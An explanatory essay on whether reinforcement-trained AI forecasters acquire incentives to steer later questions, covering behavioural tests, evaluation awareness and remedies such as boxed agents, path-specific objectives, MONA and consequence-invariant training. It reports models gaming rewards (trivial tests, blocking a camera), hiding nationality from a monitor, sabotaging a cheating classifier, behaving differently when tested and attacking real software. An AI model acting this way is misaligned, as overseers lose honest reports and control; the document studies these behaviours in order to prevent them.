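For language models, the question has shifted from which algorithms cooperate with their own future to what a model trained by reinforcement learning ends up pursuing. A 2026 forum post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, considers models that pursue reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker pursues a high score only on the current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also pursues high scores for other or later copies of itself, so only this kind has a reason to steer future questions.

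The post argues that training can favor neither motive. If episodes are isolated, a model motivated to help later episodes can't do so, so it behaves like a model with the narrower motive and receives the same updates. Training pushes against the wider motive only when episodes interact and helping another episode lowers the reward in the current one. For example, developers may train a model to confess in a separate episode if it cheated in an earlier one. A model that covers up the cheating then loses the reward for confessing. A similar pressure arises when several copies work on shared code and each earns reward for its own subtask.

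The diagram implies that the questions should be isolated, which closes the path and removes the reward for steering. But isolation also removes opportunities for training to penalise a steering motive that came from elsewhere. Such a motive might come from pretraining, since a lot of text treats all copies of a model as one individual. A model might also learn to behave well during training in order to keep its wider aims.

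For near-future models that do seek reward, the post gives 55 per cent to the on-episode kind, 25 per cent to a beyond-episode kind that protects its motives in this way, and 20 per cent to a beyond-episode kind that doesn't. These are one writer's tentative judgements. The main empirical evidence is a transcript in which a model sabotages a classifier meant to catch cheating in other episodes. Researchers had deliberately trained that model to cheat. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post on predicting AI motivations, makes the more general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results after deployment, depending on what motivated it.

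Outer loops have also become more common. *MAGE* (2026) applies meta-reinforcement learning, or learning how to learn, to language agents. It gives 10 points for succeeding in an episode and −10 for failing, with small penalties for invalid actions and long outputs, so the reward covers everything that an early step led to. Selection may also continue once a system is in use. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked how its causal graph of training would apply to models that keep learning after deployment. The reply was to choose a particular time and model everything that gives a behaviour influence at that time. For an answerer, this adds an arrow from the scores on live questions back to the policy, which reopens the path through later questions.

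Redwood Research also describes a "deployment influence seeker", a system whose goal is for developers to select it, even if it gets less reward. If developers choose checkpoints by live performance, this system would give much the same answers as one whose goal is to raise the average live score.

### A behavioural test for a finished system

Carlsmith concludes that a close look at the training process should reveal many of its incentives, but that experiments are also needed. In one experiment that needs no access to the training code, the tester writes pairs of prompts with the same question and evidence that differ only in a detail that matters for later questions. By the response-incentive criterion, an answerer that optimizes only the current score has no incentive to respond to that detail.

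In the concert example, both prompts ask for the chance of rain at the first concert and give the same weather data. In one, the organiser has already signed the contract for the second venue. In the other, the organiser will choose between the park and the hall after reading the forecast. An honest forecaster reports 0.60 both times. With the organiser who responds smoothly, a forecaster trained on the season total reports 0.60 in the first case and 0.66 in the second.

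Language models are noisy, so one pair proves nothing. Suppose that the difference between paired reports has a standard deviation of 0.2. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.06, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no shift, the number of pairs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 87.2

which means about 88 pairs. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent, which statisticians call the power of the test. The number grows with the inverse square of the shift. A shift of 0.03 needs about 350 pairs, and the 0.0012 that goes with an influence of 0.01 needs about 218,000, so very weak steering is out of reach.

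Averaging several answers to each prompt can reduce the noise. If all the noise came from randomness in the model's sampling, averaging four answers per prompt would halve the standard deviation, and 22 pairs would be enough instead of 88. The tester would collect the same number of answers but write far fewer scenarios. The scenarios must still be varied, because 88 repetitions of one concert would measure only how the model treats that concert.

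Several things other than steering could make the paired reports differ. For example, a model might, out of caution, overstate the risk of rain whenever someone is about to act on the forecast. To separate steering from caution, the tester can write half of the scenarios so that a *low* forecast leads to the easier question. Steering then lowers the report in those scenarios and raises it in the rest, while caution raises it in both. The tester reverses the sign of the difference in the low-forecast scenarios before averaging, and the effect of caution cancels out. Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the name of the venue, show how much the reports change with wording alone.

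The detail must also be irrelevant to the current question. An organiser who has booked the hall may have seen a bad forecast elsewhere, so an honest answerer could reasonably take the booking as evidence of rain. Stating why the organiser booked the hall prevents this inference.

A model whose numbers pass the test could still steer through the follow-up questions it suggests, because suggesting a question doesn't make its answer less accurate. The tester should also record which follow-ups the model suggests, and whether it suggests the easy one more often when the organiser is free to choose.

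The paired test also misses a forecaster that has learned to add 0.06 to every report. Comparing the reports with outcomes would reveal this, but a single outcome is much noisier than a difference between two reports. If the true chances are around 0.6, the comparison needs about 520 resolved questions to match the paired test's power.

If the test finds a shift, the developer can run the same pairs on a checkpoint from before the last stage of training to see whether that stage produced it. The developer can also run the 2020 unit tests on the training procedure itself, since Krueger and colleagues intended them partly for comparing learning algorithms.

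### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that the answerer treats the test like ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives reason to doubt this. The institute tests leading models before release and found that several of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind that summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in its account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), that in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

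A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave the same way. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance", and objects that Anthropic published little about how much awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. Anthropic did report that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but this doesn't show whether the model would have chosen differently without that awareness.

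peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such an effect by varying one sentence, much as the paired test does. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1 the rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick study of one environment, and its writer calls it very tentative, but a fall of that size could easily hide steering from a tester.

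A model's understanding of a test's purpose may matter more than its awareness of being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the test's objective shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or wrong. All six models also did worse in the tests than in real use, so awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better.

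In the paired test, the organiser's freedom to choose the next venue should therefore be one detail among many, and the model should see the two prompts in separate conversations. If the model suspects a test equally in both prompts, its suspicion can't create a difference between its responses, but it can suppress one. If the critical detail makes one prompt look more like a test than the other, it could also cause a false alarm, so the tester should check whether the model mentions evaluation more often in one version.

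Finding a shift is therefore stronger evidence than finding none. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after the model tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real.

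Tests for steering are meant to find models that optimize for their scores on later questions, but these models have an incentive to pass the tests by hiding that they do so. They must be deployed to influence later questions, so they benefit from looking good to testers. A model that optimizes only its score on the current question has no such incentive, because deployment doesn't affect that score.

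One way round this is to run the experiment in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits, because each has its own blind spots. Similarly, an organiser can flip a coin before each question to decide whether to fix the next venue in advance or leave it open, and truthfully tell the forecaster which. The questions are real, so the forecaster has nothing artificial to notice. This requires a larger sample, because the two groups no longer contain matching questions. If honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, detecting a shift of 0.06 takes about 390 questions in each group.

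## Changing the design to remove the incentive

To stop an answerer from steering later questions, a developer can cut an arrow on the path from the answer to later scores, remove the later scores from the objective, or make the gains along the path cancel out. Erasure, joint scoring and set-valued answers deal mainly with an answer's effect on its own question. Every change leaves some other path in place and relies on an assumption about the asker, the scorer or the training process.

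### Changing where the questions come from

**Settling each question before asking the next** cuts the arrow from W₂ to Y₁, so a later question can't affect the current score. The path A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → R₂ remains, so the rule needs per-question reward as well. The rule also assumes that settled scores are final, which is false if the scorer revises them whenever better rainfall records arrive. Setting a date after which no correction changes the reward prevents this.

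**Fixing the list in advance** cuts the arrow from B₂ to Q₂ but leaves the path A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ in place. It works only if the asker keeps to the list. An asker who writes down "if the forecast is 0.8 or more, ask about the hall" has fixed a rule instead of a question, so the first answer still determines what is asked. Earlier answers also affect what is asked if the asker skips questions that those answers have made uninteresting. Choosing the next question by the previous *resolution* is safe if no answer can affect that resolution. For example, Saturday's rain can determine Sunday's question without giving the forecaster any influence over it.

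Using a fixed list only some of the time can still leave the forecaster with an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the organiser flips a coin after receiving the first forecast, and on heads takes the second question from a fixed list. If the organiser responds smoothly, this halves the forecaster's influence and reduces the distortion from 0.06 to 0.03. If the organiser books a hall at 0.8, the forecaster still gains 0.12 on average by exaggerating and loses 0.04. In that case, the forecaster would report honestly only if the organiser used the list at least about five times in six.

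**Having someone who hasn't seen the answers choose the questions** removes the arrow from A₁ to B₂. The path A₁ → W₁ → B₂ remains, because that person may notice what readers of the answer do, and so do the paths by which readers change later outcomes. Suppose the organiser reads the first forecast, and a colleague who hasn't read it asks whether the second concert will go ahead. If the forecast was 0.8, the organiser has already booked the hall, so the chance that the concert goes ahead is 0.99 and the forecaster still gains the full 0.2401. To remove that gain, the colleague must ask about something that readers of the first forecast can't change.

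### Adjusting scores for difficulty

Another approach is to let the answer influence the next question but make all questions equally rewarding. The scorer subtracts the score that an honest answerer would expect on that question. For the squared-error score, this baseline is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true probability, so

E[adjusted score] = −(*r* − *p*)²

An honest answer now has an expected score of zero on every question. In the two-question example, the honest forecaster expects a total of 0 and the exaggerator expects −0.04. The diagram keeps all its arrows, so it still admits a control incentive on Q₂, but both sides of the control test are 0. An extra question also leaves an honest forecaster's expected total unchanged, so the forecaster no longer has an incentive to prolong the questioning or cut it short.

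The baseline requires *p*, which is what the asker wanted to find out. The scorer therefore has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate bring back part of the incentive. If the baselines understate the gap between the hall question and the outdoor one by 0.04, the smooth organiser's forecaster exaggerates by 0.01. That is a large improvement on 0.06, and an asker could probably accept it.

Letting the answerer influence the baseline is worse. Suppose the scorer takes the answerer's own report as the estimate of *p*, and so subtracts 1 − *r*(1 − *r*). The expected score becomes

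(*r* − *p*)(1 − 2*r*)

which is highest at *r* = (1 + 2*p*)/4. For a true chance of 0.6 the forecaster reports 0.55, and for 0.99 it reports 0.745. It gains by making each question look harder than it is. The easy question is also still worth 0.12 more than the hard one, half the original gap.

Using the forecaster's past scores as the baseline also fails. If the baseline for the second question is the forecaster's own first score, the first score cancels out of the total, so the forecaster is no longer rewarded for accuracy on the first question.

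The baseline must also be updated as events occur. In the earlier ice-cream van example, a baseline calculated in March would not include the effect of a forecast that alarms the owner, so the full gain of 0.16 would return.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a physical barrier to remove an arrow from the diagram. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and every remaining step gets a reward of 0 before the operator can leave. The agent maximises its reward for the current episode only.

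```
Episode 1                                     Episode 2

Output -----> Room -----> Reward 1     +----> Room -----> Reward 2
                |                      |
                +--> Outside world ----+
                (after the door opens)
```

By the time an output can affect the outside world, the rewards for its episode are final. The output may still affect rewards in later episodes through what the operator does outside, but the objective gives those rewards no weight. So no path runs from an output through the outside world to a reward that has weight in the objective.

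An episode can contain many questions, and the agent maximises its total reward over the episode. The path A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → R₂ therefore remains inside the room, where the agent could lead the operator from a hard question to an easy one. Allowing only one question per episode would remove this path as well.

Because the operator must give the reward before the door opens, the design suits work that the operator can judge on the spot, such as a proof or a research proposal, but not a rain forecast, which can only be checked later. The agent has an incentive to be convincing, and its reward depends on correctness only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues consider this a fault that people can fix by trial and error, because an agent that deceives the operator still gains nothing by affecting the world outside. They also discuss an agent that threatens to cause damage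 outside unless it gets a high reward. The agent would find it hard to make this threat credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

Even a perfect room isn't enough, because the agent acts on a *learned* model of the world. It might model the reward as whatever the operator types, or as whatever a certain memory cell contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data equally well. An agent using the memory-cell model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a causal influence diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

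The remedy used in BoMAI is to favour models that need little memory. BoMAI's candidate models are simple computer programs, each limited to ℓ cells of memory during an episode but with unlimited memory between episodes. The agent gives each model a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, for example, ten extra cells divide the weight by about 1,000. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode has to track only the room, so it should need less memory than a model in which outside events determine the current reward.

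Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. They prove that the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. The evidence for the assumption is also thin. It consists of a finding that memory use increased with the size of the environment among programs in the upper half of a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of models.

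### Leaving the effect on questions out of the objective

A developer who can't remove a causal link from the environment can leave it out when calculating the agent's reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of an environment "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their agent maximises only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate variables.

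To calculate this path-specific objective, the developer chooses a default action *d* and works out Z_d, the values that the delicate variables Z would have taken after *d*. The developer then scores every candidate action *a* as if Z had those values, so the agent maximises E[U] with the action set to *a* and Z set to Z_d. This removes the incentive to control Z, because the modified diagram has no directed path from the action to Z. The control test uses the same kind of nested counterfactual to detect such an incentive.

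In the two-question example, suppose Q₂ is the delicate variable and the default is a report of 0.5, which leads to the outdoor question. An honest report of 0.6 then earns 0.76 + 0.75 = 1.51, and a report of 0.8 earns 0.72 + 0.75 = 1.47. If the default were 0.9, which leads to the hall question, the totals would be 1.7501 and 1.7101, so the honest report earns 0.04 more under either default.

The path-specific objective still includes effects along paths that avoid Q₂. Suppose the forecaster can add a table of past weather to its first answer. A length penalty deducts 0.01 for the table, but the table raises the second score by 0.05, whichever question comes next. This effect follows the path A₁ → A₂ → R₂, so the path-specific objective rewards the forecaster for adding the table. Per-question reward ignores later scores, so it does not reward this kind of useful planning across questions.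 The path A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ also remains in the path-specific objective unless the developer treats the later outcome as delicate too.

The values the developer fills in must not depend on anything downstream of the actual action, or the incentive returns. Difficulty-adjusted scores need a looser rule. Their baseline has to depend on which question the answer led to, because that is how it cancels the gain, but the answer must not affect the baseline in any other way.

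The main practical problem is that the organiser asks only one second question, so nobody observes the score on the other. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions. They suggest filling in the delicate values by simulating a trusted default policy, writing a rule for how the values normally change, or freezing them at their current level.

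In a toy problem used to test the method, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person were always on the path goes the long way. When 10 per cent of its actions are random, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path. A forecaster trained this way would make full use of an easy question that arose, but would not try to bring one about.

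Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty. All three ways of filling in the interests slowed their drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent extra training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

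The simulated readers' interests drifted even when recommendations were completely random, because the readers came to like whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if untargeted influence does little harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. An example can disprove stability, but they know of no general way to prove it.

### Approval in place of later rewards

*MONA* uses an overseer's approval, rather than later rewards, to give an agent foresight. At each step, the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

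The paper's theorem compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning for an action *a*ᵢ that affects the state *s*ᵢ and, through it, all later states and rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step *i* onwards, because of the paths

*a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → … → *s*ⱼ → *r*ⱼ

A MONA agent has a control incentive on *s*ᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, but on nothing later. Later rewards are no longer utility nodes, and no utility node lies downstream of them. (Strictly, the graphical criterion proves only that the diagrams *admit* the incentives that the theorem lists.)

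In a series of questions, this removes the reward for every path from A₁ to R₂ but leaves the path from A₁ to the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain from an answer that only looks useful.

One of the paper's experiments resembles steering a future question, because the model's first output becomes part of its second task. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the tests it passed, and had ten times the weight of the test score.

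Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward during training, but its code did better on held-out tests. The researchers ran each method ten times with the same step-by-step scores, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code also counted towards writing the tests. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they suspect this affected what it explored.

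In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched the nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. For one pair of applicants with identical finances, it wrote a more doubtful summary for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality detected almost none.

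When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The monitor seems to have mattered little, because the result was similar in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty.

The third experiment varied how far ahead a simulated agent optimised. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in both boxes. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in only one box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

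Approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on a frozen model's decision from the rewritten text, the agent began to encode nationality again, this time for the frozen model to detect. If an organiser waited until September to rate the April forecast and based the rating on the season's scores, that would similarly reopen the path to later questions.

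An overseer who predicts the future perfectly can cause the same problem. The paper proves that if approval equals the expected future reward under the best policy, the MONA agent behaves optimally for the whole run. In the two-question example, that approval would be 0.9901 after a report of 0.8 and 0.75 after a report of 0.6, so the forecaster would exaggerate exactly as it does under summed reward. The short horizon protects the asker only if approval measures how useful the answer is to the asker, rather than how well the answerer will score later.

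The researchers didn't claim that MONA guarantees good behaviour. An agent could find a harmful long-term plan by accident, or pursue one because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. They also advised against using the method on early-2025 systems, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

### Consequence-invariant training

In the Scientist AI design of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, a predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow, by Bayes' rule, from a prior and a fixed dataset. Informally, no part of training, including the objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint, may favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. This condition removes the arrow from the world after deployment to the training signal. The arrows from answers to readers, later questions and later events remain.

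The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Consider a fair coin that somebody will toss next week. Swapping heads and tails leaves the past as it is and doesn't change any probability under the prior. Let σ be any relabelling with these two properties, and let σ*y* be the statement *y* after relabelling. If Q(*y* | *x*) is the predictor's probability for *y* given *x*, the relabelled predictor σQ answers that question with Q(σ*y* | σ*x*). Then

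- a predictor Q is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q for every σ
- an objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every Q and σ
- a training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

An objective that rewarded a predictor for making the coin land heads would violate the second condition, because the relabelled predictor would favour tails and receive a lower reward.

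The ideal predictor satisfies the first condition. If *D* is the dataset and P the prior, its answer is P(*y*, *x*, *D*) ÷ P(*x*, *D*). Relabelling does not change *D*, because the data lie in the past, and it preserves the prior probability of every combination of events. The ratio therefore stays the same. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant under relabelling, but not every predictor produced during training, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

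In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Because up and down are symmetric, an invariant predictor must treat +5 and −5 as mirror images. It can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, but the symmetry still allows it to steer towards 0.

The symmetry also allows a predictor to push the number *away* from 0, by forecasting a 0.75 chance of moving further out. Each forecast would match the true probability and have an expected squared-error score of 0.8125, compared with 0.75 for a forecast of 0.5. So this symmetry alone doesn't rule out steering towards a more predictable world, though other relabellings may. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable relabellings there are, which they leave as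 an open question. They also say that the formal condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal one needs more work.

A separate theorem bounds the probability that a dangerous predictor arises by chance. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. The argument that the share is small applies to serious harms that require many coordinated errors, so it does not cover a forecaster that adds 0.06 to each report.

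### When consequences enter the next dataset

Developers will eventually want to train a new predictor on more recent data, some of which the old predictor's answers will have influenced. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allow the use of such data if the observations enter a later training run as ordinary records. They claim that training still doesn't reward the predictor for manipulating future data collection, because the current run uses only its fixed dataset.

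```
Dataset 1 --> Predictor 1 --> World --> Dataset 2 --> Predictor 2
    |              |                        |              |
    +------+-------+                        +------+-------+
           |                                       |
           v                                       v
        Score 1                                 Score 2
```

The diagram supports this claim for each run taken separately. When Predictor 1 is the decision, only Score 1 counts, and no path leads from Predictor 1 through the world to Score 1. A path does lead from Predictor 1 to Score 2, but Score 2 has a weight of zero. When Predictor 2 is the decision, Dataset 2 is already fixed.

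That weight is no longer zero if developers select *across* runs. Suppose a company has two training recipes and deploys a predictor from each in a different town. A year later, it keeps the recipe whose predictor was more accurate on its own town's records. The recipe is the decision, and accuracy on the new records is the utility. With the organiser who books a hall at 0.8, an exaggerating predictor again scores higher on average than an honest one, so the company wrongly keeps the recipe that produced the exaggerating predictor.

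This would still happen even if each training run followed every rule. The ban on using live performance to choose checkpoints therefore also needs to cover the choice of recipes, priors and data filters.

Frequent retraining makes it harder to say where one run ends and the next begins. A developer might retrain every night, starting from the previous night's weights and adding the day's outcomes to the data. Each night looks like a separate run with a fixed dataset, but over a month the predictor's own answers generate data that adjust its weights, a kind of feedback loop the design is supposed to exclude. Gradient steps that take each question as given would still not reward steering, but discarding versions that predicted poorly on a given day would reward it.

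Side effects can also build up from run to run without any incentive. If the first predictor's honest forecasts cause most concerts to be held indoors, the second dataset will contain few outdoor concerts, and the second predictor will have less evidence about them.

### Which paths each change removes

The table lists the paths for a run of two questions. For the last four changes, a path counts as removed if it no longer leads to anything that the objective or the training process rewards.

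| Change | Removes | Leaves | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle each question first | Q₂ → A₂ → W₂ → Y₁ → R₁ | A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → R₂ | settled scores stay settled |
| Fix the list in advance | A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ | A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | the asker neither skips nor reorders questions |
| Asker who hasn't seen the answers | A₁ → B₂ | A₁ → W₁ → B₂ → Q₂; A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | readers' reactions are invisible to the asker and can't affect outcomes |
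| Difficulty-adjusted scores | none, but the gains cancel | all | the baseline is accurate, and the answer affects it only through the question |
| Boxed episodes | A₁ → outside world → reward | A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → R₂ within an episode | the room is sealed, and dangerous models need more memory |
| Path-specific objective with Q₂ delicate | every path through Q₂ | A₁ → A₂ → R₂; A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | the developer can estimate the default, and side effects are mild |
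| MONA | every path to R₂ | A₁ → approval | approval doesn't depend on outcomes or reward steering |
| Consequence-invariant training | answers → world → training signal of the same run | answers → world → dataset of a later run | nobody selects across runs by live results |
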